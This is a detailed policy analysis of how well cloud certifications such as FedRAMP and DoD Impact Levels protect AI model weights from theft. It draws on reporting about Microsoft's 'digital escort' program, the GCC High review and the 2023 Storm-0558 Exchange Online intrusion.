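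Amazon and Google have been defending data centers for much longer than any AI startup has existed, and they may well be better at it. Amazon has also made commitments that few labs have matched in public. AWS (2026) pointed out in a presentation that its service terms restrict operators' access, which makes the restriction legally binding. It also described mathematical proofs that its isolation software keeps information from leaking between customers' virtual machines. If these protections apply to the weights, the 1 percent in the example might be a fair guess for the host and 10 percent for the lab.

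Hosting also puts the weights within reach of people at the host company. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that a lab's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security." Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to protecting its stronger models from corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic and hold its weights. In Habryka's view, an executive at one of them could give a team unlimited physical access to a server and let them extract the weights from memory.

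Habryka thought this unlikely, estimating about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Others in the discussion thought even that was too high, since an attempt would be a crime against a customer and ruinous if discovered. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company extends the same protections to its cloud partners as to its other deployments. But Anthropic also said its policy did not cover this threat, because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that few readers would expect "insiders" to include another company's executives.

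One commenter defended the hosts by arguing that Amazon's Nitro system, the hardware and software beneath its servers, gives no employee a way into customers' data. The security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Both points seem right, because they concern different attackers. Nitro is strong evidence that data is safe from a curious or bribed administrator working remotely, but much weaker evidence that it is safe from a team that can open the machine with its managers' approval.

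Even if a host protects the weights better than the lab does, the lab benefits most when the host's copy replaces a less secure one. In the example, moving the commercial service to a host that cut the service's risk from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the total risk from 15.4 to about 11.8 percent. But Anthropic has mostly added hosts while continuing to run its own API. No host's certification changes who can read the weights on Anthropic's research machines.

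## Defense Impact Levels 4 to 6 and the people who run the cloud

A lab that keeps its weights with a cloud company has to trust the people who maintain the company's servers. FedRAMP requires the company to screen these people but lets it decide how thoroughly. The Defense Department is stricter about services that hold its more sensitive data, with rules on the citizenship and background checks of staff, which other customers may share the hardware, and where the data may be located.

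The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, sets the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)*, dated January 2025. DISA tightened its personnel rules that September and had already marked its separation rules for Impact Level 5 (IL5) as under review.

### What the department adds to FedRAMP

A provider that wants authorization at IL4, IL5 or IL6 usually builds on its FedRAMP assessment. An independent assessor tests whether the provider meets the department's extra requirements, DISA validates the assessor's report, and a DISA official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. Some part of the department has to sponsor the application. DISA accepts only part of the risk when it grants the authorization, so an official in the unit that wants to use the service must still sign an ATO.

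| | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Controlled unclassified information | The same where it needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Up to Secret |
| Starting point | FedRAMP Moderate or High | FedRAMP High | FedRAMP High, plus controls for classified information |
| Other customers on the hardware | Sometimes commercial ones, behind strong virtual separation | Federal only | Federal only, on dedicated infrastructure |
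| Staff with access | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | US citizens |
| Minimum background investigation | Tier 2 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 with access to customer data | Tier 3, or Tier 5 for jobs with government-wide impact |

The tiers are federal categories of background investigation, numbered from 1 to 5. They partly fill the blank that SP 800-53 leaves on screening. DISA also publishes its own values for many of the other blanks. FedRAMP removed most of its values in June 2026, so if DISA has kept its own, a reader may now learn more about particular settings from an Impact Level than from "FedRAMP High".

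A provisional authorization applies to a specific service, not to the company that sells it. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for example, limits the company's IL5 approval to specific products and requires customers to run them under a set of restrictions called Assured Workloads.

### Which additions would protect weights

DISA wrote these requirements to protect the department's information and networks, but several would also make weights harder to steal from an accredited region.

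The staff rules are probably the most useful. A host's administrators who can reach customer data at IL5 need a Tier 4 investigation, which is a real obstacle for a foreign intelligence service trying to place someone in the job. Administrators must also log in with a hardware token, through a system that serves only the dedicated infrastructure, so a stolen login for the host's commercial cloud wouldn't work there. Department policy calls for a stronger, federally approved credential for everyone who administers its systems, but DISA acknowledges that the department isn't enforcing this on cloud companies' staff.

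Separation matters because an attacker can rent space in a cloud and look for a flaw that gives access to another customer's virtual machine. At IL5, DISA's guide requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government, which should remove most potential attackers. But elsewhere the guide allows separation by software (logical separation). DISA planned to update the IL5 rules in coordination with the National Security Agency, so a buyer who cares about separation should ask which version the assessor applied.

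IL6 goes much further. The provider must keep the service in a closed environment inside a facility approved for classified work, and customers reach it through the department's Secret network or another approved circuit. An intruder who took over an inference server there would have to carry a terabyte of weights out of the building or get it across the boundary of a classified network, instead of simply uploading it to an internet storage account.

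Other additions do little to protect weights. The department puts firewalls and monitoring equipment, called a cloud access point, between its own network and commercial clouds. This equipment protects the department from the cloud, and DISA notes that it does not protect the application running in the cloud. The location rule keeps the department's data under US jurisdiction, but a lab can store another copy of the model anywhere.

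As with FedRAMP, even the strongest of these protections apply only to the copy of the weights inside the accredited region. Suppose 40 vetted administrators can reach the weights in an IL5 region, while 300 researchers can read the same weights on the lab's own machines. The department's rules would cover only the administrators, and a foreign intelligence service looking for a recruit would presumably start with the researchers.

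Unlike FedRAMP, DISA counts the provider's organization as part of the boundary, including its corporate network and facilities, because the service inherits their weaknesses. If a lab held its own provisional authorization, this might expose some of its internal systems to review. When Amazon hosts Claude, though, the provider is Amazon, so the boundary takes in Amazon's corporate network and facilities rather than Anthropic's.

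### Microsoft's digital escorts

In the January 2025 guide, DISA wrote of IL4 and IL5 systems that "No Foreign persons may have such access." By then, Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain these systems for nearly a decade, a practice the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed in July 2025.

An engineer in China filed a ticket to do a job, such as updating a firewall. A "digital escort", a US worker with a security clearance, picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the federal cloud. One staffing firm had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's China-based staff. Its job ad offered pay from $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills only as a preference.

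Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who took the idea to the government, said defense officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to do the maintenance. Microsoft thought this would cost too much.

Microsoft said in its defense that its foreign engineers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems." It said it trained the escorts, a US employee reviewed requests under a process called Lockbox, and automated code reviews gave further protection. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, considered the remaining risk minimal because of these controls and the audit logs.

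The escort arrangement also had a precedent in NIST's maintenance guidance, which had long allowed foreign or uncleared workers if their supervisor was cleared and "technically qualified." Microsoft's escorts had the clearances, but ProPublica found that they often lacked the expertise. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that an escort would have "no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He added that such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the escort at least provided a recording and a witness.

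Much of the disagreement is about what "access" means. Microsoft treated it as a question of who enters the commands. DISA described its main concern more broadly, as staff who could gain access to the department's information or whose responsibilities "can affect the security" of the systems that handle it. An engineer who writes commands for somebody else to paste seems to fit that description, so Microsoft's reading looks weaker, although DISA had accepted the arrangement, at least on paper.

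### What the security plan disclosed

Microsoft said it had told the government about escorting and that the government had approved it. ProPublica obtained the security plan Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. Two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, in several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access," Microsoft explained that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed access to the government cloud.

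Microsoft didn't disclose that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing firm. The plan never mentioned China or foreign engineers. A careful reviewer could have asked who the unscreened people were, but nothing in the passage would have prompted the question. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, hadn't known about the practice and called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor."

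The independent assessor was in a better position to ask. Microsoft paid a firm called Kratos for its initial authorizations and annual assessments, and said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its work establishes whether a provider has documented its controls accurately, but did not say whether Microsoft had done so or whether its own assessors knew that foreign workers were involved. It strongly denied a former Microsoft employee's claim that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted.

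The department also missed a direct warning. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former contractor at the staffing firm, complained to a Defense Department hotline. ProPublica reported that DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three others, closed the case, and referred the matter to DISA's management. When reporters asked about escorts a year later, a DISA spokesperson at first couldn't find anyone who had heard of them.

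ProPublica did not establish that any escorted engineer had attacked a government system, and noted that this would be difficult to know. It also didn't report whether escorts worked on machines that held model weights. But Microsoft's government cloud offers OpenAI's models, and the escort arrangement would have suited a state intelligence service that wanted to copy them. A Chinese intelligence officer could have pressed an engineer to include an extra command in a routine fix, and a vetted American would have run it. The escort's background check would not have prevented this, because the escort had no wish to steal anything.

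### What changed after July 2025

Within days, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using China-based teams for the department's cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access those systems, as ProPublica reported. A memorandum published on July 18 ordered a review of cloud providers' insider threat programs, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

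In August Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern, opened an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security, and required a new third-party audit. According to ProPublica, he said the escort program "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk. By then his department had already retreated from "never", telling reporters that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country of origin.

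Since September 2025, ProPublica reported, DISA's revised guide has allowed only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud systems. Escorts must be technically qualified in the systems they give others access to. Providers must log who escorted whom, the engineer's country of origin, the commands run and the settings changed.

Congress added a statutory ban in December 2025, but the published summaries differ on whom it covers. ProPublica and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describe a ban on people located in China and other adversarial countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of those countries. GovWin IQ adds that the ban applies even under US supervision and that the department must review its existing cloud contracts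 for violations.

These changes are improvements, because a qualified escort is much more likely to recognize a command that copies a large file, and the logs would help investigators afterwards. But a state intelligence service can also recruit an engineer in a friendly country, and the rules still let that engineer's commands into the accredited region if the escort sees nothing wrong with them. The changes also apply only to the department's cloud, and ProPublica found that Microsoft had used a similar escort arrangement in a government cloud for civilian agencies.

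### Trusting the supplier

An Impact Level also does not show whether the department trusts the companies whose products run on the accredited platform. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk less than a year after Claude models gained IL4 and IL5 approval on Amazon's cloud.

The dispute began in February 2026, when President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down over concerns that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

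Two courts reached different results under different legal rules. In late August, a federal judge in California held that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* adds that she found no credible threat behind the designation, and that the department was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism during contract negotiations.

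On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work the department considered authorized. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The technology trade association CCIA also objected, arguing in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

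As Katsas describes it, the department fears what Anthropic might do to its own model. Amazon's security can't rule that out, because Amazon runs the model that Anthropic delivers. Neither court's reported reasoning concerns stolen weights or a weakness in Amazon's cloud, so the designation is poor evidence about how well either company protects the weights.

The two decisions can therefore conflict for a long time. Two months after the appeals court ruled, Anthropic still listed Claude in Amazon's GovCloud as FedRAMP High.

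## Microsoft GCC High: how much paid assessors and federal reviewers could see

Defense officials missed Microsoft's digital escorts partly because nobody asked who the "non-screened personnel" were. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for specific evidence about another Microsoft product, GCC High, for more than three years. FedRAMP approved the product even though the reviewers never got all of that evidence.

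Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 email and office software for agencies and defense contractors with sensitive information. In 2026, ProPublica reconstructed the product's FedRAMP review from the program's internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The case does not involve AI models, but it is an unusually well-documented example of how little the people behind a FedRAMP High approval may have seen.

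### What the reviewers asked for

In early 2020, Melinda Rogers, then the Justice Department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High for the department. An independent assessor and the department itself had already evaluated it. Her decision put GCC High on the FedRAMP Marketplace as "in process." The application reached FedRAMP that April for a final review that should have been fairly simple.

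The reviewers soon noticed that Microsoft had left out its data flow diagrams. These show each step information takes between servers and how the provider protects it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit, but a general statement that a service uses encryption doesn't show that every step is encrypted. A system might decrypt and re-encrypt a message several times on its way, and an intruder at any of those points could read it.

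Microsoft said drawing the diagrams for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, its email service. Months later, the company sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where the service encrypted and decrypted data. FedRAMP then gave Microsoft a template with the level of detail it expected, but the diagrams Microsoft returned still fell short, and one former reviewer told ProPublica that the reviewers never got past Exchange.

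By October 2023, FedRAMP's staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions. Brian Conrad, the program's interim director, told Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending the review and that the company would have to start over if it still wanted approval. The 480 hours are about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over three and a half years, so most of the delay was probably waiting.

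### Why the diagrams never came

Microsoft blames FedRAMP. John Bergin, the company's main contact with the program, said there was no standard for the drawings, so the reviewers could always find something missing. He called the requests a "rock fetching exercise." A Microsoft spokesperson said the company found other ways to share the information and provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout.

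People familiar with Microsoft's technology gave a different explanation. They said the company had built its cloud services on decades-old code that its own engineers struggled to map. One reviewer compared the result to a "pile of spaghetti pies." Microsoft acknowledges that its platform is unusually complex but says that its products meet federal requirements and that since 2023 it has prioritized redesigning and isolating its systems.

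Former FedRAMP staff said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, which makes it hard to believe that the request was impossible. But Microsoft's complaint has some support. After a strategy session with assessors in fiscal year 2024, FedRAMP proposed that every assessment firm train its staff in data flow diagrams and encryption, because these were common problem areas in the firms' work. Other companies' paperwork evidently had these problems too, and FedRAMP may not have explained clearly enough what it wanted.

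Without the missing diagrams, the reviewers couldn't tell whether Microsoft had left data unencrypted. One reviewer told Justice Department officials that each time the team had managed to see inside a "black box," it had found an issue, which was a good reason to worry about the parts it hadn't seen.

### Why FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway

Microsoft and the Justice Department both objected to starting over. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the department and the independent assessor. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, backed him.

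Bergin had a point, because FedRAMP decides which firms may act as assessors. If it doesn't believe an assessor's conclusions, its problem is arguably with the assessor, not the provider. But under that approach, nobody in FedRAMP would catch an assessor's mistakes, and the White House, in its 2024 policy memorandum, told the program to do its own examination of providers' architectures and encryption. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company said there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the GCC High decisions, and that Rogers stood by the department's evaluation as rigorous.

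Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's permanent director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. The team got through only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found "fundamental" problems there, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. It concluded that there was "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

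When ProPublica read these findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said he would associate such language with a rejection. Microsoft said FedRAMP had never given it this feedback.

The reviewers felt unable to refuse because GCC High was already in wide use. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies deploy it during the review, and other agencies had taken the Justice Department's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Microsoft had also sold it to defense contractors such as Boeing. The Pentagon requires its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, so some contractors feared that a refusal would threaten their contracts. The reviewers wrote that withholding approval "would impact multiple agencies" and called approval with conditions a "better value."

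FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024. In an attached report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and urged agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

This decision was defensible, because a refusal would not have moved the agencies' data off Microsoft's servers quickly, and the conditions gave FedRAMP a way to keep pressing for fixes. But it means that a service can be labeled "FedRAMP High" either because it satisfied the reviewers or because they thought rejecting it would be too disruptive. Agencies could read the attached report, but the public learned of the reviewers' doubts only when ProPublica published them more than a year later.

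Microsoft published a longer reply, *Built on Trust*, in March 2026. In it, Lorimer (2026), the company vice president responsible for Office 365, called the reporting flawed and described the review as "comprehensive and exhaustive." Lorimer argued that repeated exchanges with reviewers are normal for a very large cloud service, and that FedRAMP approvals routinely include plans for fixing remaining problems. Lorimer added that Microsoft has GCC High audited every year, monitors it continuously, and makes the full security package available to agencies. Microsoft also told ProPublica that it had met FedRAMP's conditions.

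Some of this fits ProPublica's reporting that approvals with conditions are not unusual. But Lorimer doesn't mention the diagrams or explain how a review could be exhaustive if the final team examined only two services.

### How assessors get the work and how they can lose it

A firm that wants to assess cloud services for FedRAMP first needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a nonprofit that evaluates laboratories and inspection bodies. FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide*, a training script from before the 2026 rules, describes a qualification process that takes a year and includes a practical exercise. FedRAMP then decides whether to recognize the firm. Each assessment needs at least a senior assessor, a junior assessor and a penetration tester.

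FedRAMP (2026) kept most of this system in its new rules. A2LA checks each firm every year and fully reassesses it every two years. The firm must complete at least two assessments every two years, report any foreign ownership or influence, and test services accurately. Its conclusions must be "not influenced by provider demands." A firm that has advised a provider on a service can't assess that service for the next two years.

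The two-year gap stops firms from grading their own advice, but the provider still chooses and pays the assessor. One provider told GAO that its assessor cost about $367,000. Another said it had difficulty finding an assessor that matched its "priorities and budget." This may only mean that good firms are busy and expensive, but it also shows that providers shop around. An assessor that reports many failures might reasonably worry that the client won't hire it again next year.

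FedRAMP can discipline a firm whose work is poor. The training script sets out three steps:

- **Consultation** is for minor deficiencies, such as incomplete testing. FedRAMP meets the firm, which then has ten business days to submit a plan for correcting them.
- **In Remediation** is for repeated or more serious problems. FedRAMP labels the firm on the Marketplace and stops reviewing the affected package until its director approves a formal plan.
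- **Revoked** is for severe failures. The firm loses its recognition and must requalify, and a second revocation is permanent.

These penalties could counteract the financial pressure only if FedRAMP notices when an assessor has been too lenient. It can hardly do that without checking some of the assessor's work itself, as it tried to do with GCC High.

### Doubts that stayed out of the official reports

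Microsoft hired two assessors for GCC High, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately told the program in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. The reviewer said both recommended the product anyway.

FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to use this confidential channel because it recognized that a firm might not want to criticize a paying client in an official report. FedRAMP's own disciplinary rules may have added to the problem, because the training script lists a conditional recommendation among the reasons for placing a firm in remediation. If the same standard applied in 2020, an assessor with serious doubts had to either recommend approval without conditions or refuse and risk losing the client.

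The channel alerted FedRAMP to problems it might otherwise have missed. But an agency that read only the official reports would have seen the recommendations but not the doubts. People who had worked with FedRAMP acknowledged to ProPublica that the channel undermined the purpose of having independent assessors.

Kratos disputes this account. It stands by its recommendation and "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required, and that Kratos's talks with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration, not back-channeling. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Microsoft said it knew of no back-channeling and that its openness with auditors would have made any unnecessary.

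FedRAMP believed that Kratos "should be pushing back" on Microsoft more and placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can eventually lead to a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. The plan is evidence that FedRAMP was unhappy with Kratos's work, but it doesn't show what the firm said in private.

GSA, which runs FedRAMP, rejects the broader criticism. It told ProPublica that the system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" as long as the assessors are professionals who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. It said that assessors with concerns should record them in a formal finding so that the provider can fix the problem. GSA did not respond to questions about the confidential channel.

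FedRAMP would have had little reason to encourage private warnings if it had trusted assessors to put everything in their reports. Encouraging them suggests that FedRAMP's own staff knew the system sometimes didn't work the way GSA's answer says it should. Being paid by the client doesn't prove that an assessor is biased, since companies also pay their financial auditors.

### How good are the assessments?

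There is little systematic evidence on this, much of it from GAO and some of it favorable. In GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (December 2019), 22 of 23 agencies said third-party assessments were beneficial, and the remaining one had no experience with them. Agency officials said the assessors' work let them spend less time on their own reviews. That is useful if the assessments are good, but it also makes a poor assessment less likely to be caught later.

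For ten systems at four agencies, GAO checked whether the agency had summarized its tests of the controls it was responsible for, and found that only three of the ten reports were complete. GSA itself had failed to summarize the results for 17 controls on one of its systems. Officials also told GAO that the quality of approved packages varied, and that packages that went through an agency, as GCC High's did, seemed to get a less detailed review than those approved by a central board, a route that no longer exists.

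For its 2024 review, GAO questioned 13 cloud providers, and three reported problems with assessors. Two of them said assessors interpreted FedRAMP's requirements inconsistently. GAO cautioned that its sample doesn't represent providers in general. Providers may also be biased, because a strict reading of a requirement usually costs them more.

FedRAMP's own complaints are harder to dismiss. FedRAMP said in its training proposal that assessors' work persistently fell below its standards for documentation and for accurate, complete testing, so providers had to resubmit their packages. It proposed a practical exam for penetration testers, who had not previously needed to pass one. But it also proposed dropping the certification requirement for junior assessors and cutting annual training from 32 hours to 24, because assessment firms had complained about costs.

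None of this measures how often assessors pass a service that has a serious flaw. To find out, FedRAMP could have a second team retest a random sample of approved services. Its 2024 review of GCC High was a little like such a retest, and the reviewers found fundamental problems in both services they examined. But the review covered only one product, which had a troubled history, so it is weak evidence of how often assessors miss serious flaws in general.

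### A smaller FedRAMP with stricter rules

According to ProPublica, FedRAMP now has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. That is about $15,000 a year for each of the 662 offerings FedRAMP counted in July 2026. The $367,000 that one provider paid for a single assessment is about 24 times that.

Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that FedRAMP has made significant reforms since GCC High arrived in 2020 and operates with stronger oversight. It also said that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies the information they need to decide, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough." Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the 2024 memorandum, thinks this role is too narrow. He believes the public expects FedRAMP to protect the public's interests when agencies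 share data with cloud companies.

GSA's position is harder to accept because agencies don't reliably do their part. In June 2026, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that four agencies had fully monitored only three of the eight cloud systems it examined, and that some agencies had not shown that they reviewed the reports their providers sent. GAO chose a small sample, but these agencies would presumably have struggled to investigate the unknown risks in a product as large as GCC High.

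The 2026 rules address some of what went wrong. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to inspect a provider's safeguards at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not to rely on documents or screenshots. The provider has to show that a safeguard exists and works, so a white paper about an encryption strategy would not be enough. A provider that says its firewall blocks certain traffic, for example, could show the assessor the firewall's configuration and figures on what it has blocked.

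FedRAMP also wants assessors to report disagreements plainly, which should put doubts like those about GCC High in the official record. The provider maintains that record, but assessors must check that the provider hasn't changed the meaning of their findings.

On the newer program path, where FedRAMP itself decides on certification, assessors explain their findings to FedRAMP but no longer recommend for or against certification, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. This removes some of the pressure to approve a client, but it leaves more of the judgment to a very small staff. On the older agency path, assessors still make recommendations in most cases. Any provider that wants Class D under Rev5, the successor to High, has to use the agency path, which is the path Microsoft took with GCC High.

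### What an assessor would need to see to judge weight protection

The dispute over GCC High was about federal data. An assessor judging how well a lab protects its model weights would need similar evidence about those weights. This would include a diagram that traces them from the training cluster to every place that stores or runs them, and marks each point where someone could read them unencrypted.

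| What the assessor needs to know | What to inspect | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Where every copy is | Inventories of storage, including backups, training checkpoints and partner clouds | Search for very large files that the inventories omit |
| Where the weights are unencrypted | The path of each copy, with every point of decryption | Try to read them from a server's memory |
| Who can copy them | Current permissions of staff and automated accounts | Try to download a copy from a researcher's account |
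| How they could leave | Network rules, approved destinations and limits on portable drives | Try to send out a dummy file of the same size |
| Whether anyone would notice | Alarm settings and access logs | Repeat the transfer without warning the security team |

A competent penetration tester could do most of these tests. The main difficulty is getting access to the research machines and training clusters, which a FedRAMP assessment of a government service mostly leaves out. A lab could supply excellent evidence about its government servers and none about the machines where most of its staff work with the weights. The assessor would then be in a similar position to the team that saw two of GCC High's many services.

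It is hard to predict whether a lab would find this easier than Microsoft did. Most AI labs are young and have less old code to untangle. But researchers constantly create, copy and modify models, so a map of the weights could be out of date within days unless the lab tracked them automatically.

Even for systems in scope, an assessor may not assess the most relevant safeguards every year. Under Rev5, FedRAMP recommends assessing every control annually but requires it only for controls on a fixed list. The others can go up to three years between assessments, unless the last one found a problem with them. For Class D, the list includes AC-6 on limiting access, SC-28 on protecting stored information, and red team exercises. It omits SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration, AC-4 on where information may flow, and PS-3 on screening staff. So a provider could have a current certification even though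 no assessor had tested its protections against exfiltration for more than two years.

### Who could make a lab show it

An assessor can ask to see how a lab protects its weights, but it has little power to make the lab comply. If the lab refuses, the assessor can report that it lacked evidence, and the lab can hire another assessor the next year.

FedRAMP now also tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules," meaning requirements that aren't written on its website. This is a fair response to complaints like Bergin's, and it should spare providers from guessing what a reviewer wants. But FedRAMP has no written rule that requires a lab to map its weights outside the government service. If an assessor asked for such a map, the lab could refuse, and FedRAMP's instructions would require the assessor to accept the refusal.

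FedRAMP has more power because it can deny or revoke a certification. To use that power to protect model weights, it would have to write a rule about them and keep enforcing it against companies whose products agencies badly want.

An agency that sponsors a lab is in a stronger position, because FedRAMP says a sponsor should get any additional assessment or specific documents it asks for. It could ask for a test in which someone tries to smuggle out a dummy model. But sponsors usually want the product, and the Justice Department pressed FedRAMP to approve GCC High. An agency has even less reason to delay its own project over the risk of weight theft, since most of the damage would fall on the lab and on national security. Under FedRAMP 20x, a provider doesn't need a sponsor.

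Anyone who questions a lab about its weights will have the most influence before agencies depend on its product. Recent low prices may shorten that period. Under agreements the Trump administration announced in 2025, agencies could use ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica warned that cheap introductory offers can lock agencies in, as an earlier free security upgrade from Microsoft had done. AI models may be easier to replace than an email system, though, because an agency can often use several competing models through the same cloud. If so, the agency could still credibly threaten to leave a lab that refused to answer questions about its weights.

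The threat of prosecution can deter only dishonesty. The Justice Department has charged a former Accenture employee with misleading agencies and assessors about a cloud platform's security, which she denies. But a lab that openly declines to discuss its research machines has misled nobody. An agency would need a contract or a law that gave it the right to inspect how the lab protects the weights on those machines.

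## The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion and the duties of continuous monitoring

A cloud service keeps changing after its first assessment, so the government requires certified providers to carry out continuous monitoring, which includes regular scans, reports and reassessments. These should catch problems that the assessors missed and problems that arise later. In the spring of 2023, while FedRAMP's reviewers were still waiting for GCC High's diagrams, a Chinese espionage group was reading US officials' email in Microsoft's Exchange Online. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer.

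The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, interviewed Microsoft and 19 other organizations and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

### How one key opened government mailboxes

When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token that grants access for a limited time. The identity system signs the token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. A thief who has the signing key can forge tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords.

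Microsoft had separate signing keys for consumer accounts and for organizations such as government departments. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a consumer key created in 2016, which should have worked only for personal accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun listing both sets of keys in one place, but it had not adequately updated the software that distinguished them. Exchange Online therefore accepted the consumer key's signature for organizations' mailboxes. The key and this flaw together gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

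The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but ran into technical difficulties. The company had been replacing consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. Nothing alerted its staff that old keys were still active.

Storm-0558 used this access selectively. It broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

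The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, in mid-June 2023. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries in a log of mailbox access. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16. The department could see this log only because it paid for a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had. When the Commerce Department later tried to investigate its own losses, Microsoft could turn on the logging for the future but had no earlier records of this kind.

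Microsoft took another ten days to discover that the intruders were using its own key, and it has never established how they got it. It investigated 46 hypotheses and published the most probable one in a September 2023 post: a crashed system had saved a snapshot of its memory containing the key, and staff had moved the snapshot to a debugging environment that the intruders could reach. Microsoft soon realized it had no evidence that any snapshot contained the key, but didn't correct the post until March 2024. The Board also could not rule out that the intruders had taken other keys.

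Model weights could leave a lab in the same way, if someone copies them to a less protected machine for debugging. A terabyte of weights is much harder to move unnoticed than a key, but the lab would still need good logs to reconstruct the theft. The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their most powerful keys and keep those logs while each key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. A lab could adopt the same rule for its weights.

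### Was the key in the assessed scope?

The Board doesn't say whether the consumer signing system was inside the boundary that assessors had examined for the government service. The 2026 scope rule covers systems likely to handle or affect agency data, so whether it included the signing system would depend on how well Microsoft understood its own software.

The consumer system did not handle agency email. Microsoft also believed that consumer keys could not open organizations' accounts, so a provider applying the rule in good faith in 2022 might well have left the system out. An assessor who traced which keys Exchange Online accepted could have found the mistake, but FedRAMP's reviewers were struggling to get much simpler diagrams from Microsoft at the time.

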